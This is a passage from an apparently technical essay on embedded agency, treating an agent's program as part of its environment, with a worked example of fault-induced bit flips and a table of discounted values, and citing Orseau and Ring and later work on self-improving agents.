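This equation contains no action, so the model gives us nothing to choose, although we can still calculate the expected return from any state. The model extends the earlier all-environment model of the robot's battery to the whole world.

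Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take a similar approach. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory while a separate machine runs the code, then let the environment run the code as well. In their final equation, the only choice left is the initial program, up to a given length. They conclude that only whoever sets that program makes a "genuine choice", and add that programmers are part of the environment too.

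For example, they imagine a block of cells in the Game of Life with a pattern inside it that serves as its "heart". The best initial program is the arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact longest. Once the block starts to interact with its surroundings, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, but we can still compare initial arrangements by how long the heart lasts.

Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach relies on a designer who thinks about the world from outside, which Emmy can't do. The objection matters for a theory of how Emmy should reason, but less for an engineer choosing a robot's program, who is outside the robot and can compare programs before installing one.

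### Where to stop

A choice of program is worth modelling as a choice only if its effects last. Suppose the robot's program is a single bit. One value earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other earns nothing, and a fault flips the bit with probability 0.01 at each step. Installing the good program instead of the bad one raises the probability that the good program is running after t steps by 0.98ᵗ. This choice adds 1/(1 − 0.98γ) to the expected discounted reward, compared with 1/(1 − γ) if the bit never flips.

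| Discount factor | Value of the choice without faults | Value with faults | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 33.6 | 34% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 47.7 | 5% |

We can treat the program as a fixed policy over about ten steps without much error. Over a thousand steps, the state should include the program, and the engineer would do better to choose a device that detects and repairs the faults.

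We can therefore reasonably stop at a part of the agent that someone can choose and that then stays nearly the same over the period of interest. To compare finished networks, we can keep θ as the policy, but to compare training methods, we should put θ in the state and choose F. Lewandowski and colleagues also stop at this level, since their embedded automaton's memory changes but its rules for updating the memory and producing outputs don't.

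Many changes to an agent require only a small addition to the state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as sensitive to anything that changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. One of its examples is a simulated agent that needs some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. We can model this by adding the sharpness to the state and leaving the policy outside. We can even model the agent's destruction by adding only one state, which no action can leave. Living organisms are the extreme case, because the physical world can reconfigure every part of them.

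We can test the policy much as we tested P. We give the robot the same observation and memory contents at different times. If the frequencies of its actions change, something is altering the policy.

Some agents can rewrite even their learning rule. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows when such an agent can still learn reliably from independent examples, in the usual sense that enough data will probably lead to a model close to the best available one. This guarantee holds if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could come to use, where capacity is roughly how many different patterns the models can fit. A modeller can therefore let the learning rule change, as long as the capacity of the models it can lead to stays within a fixed limit.
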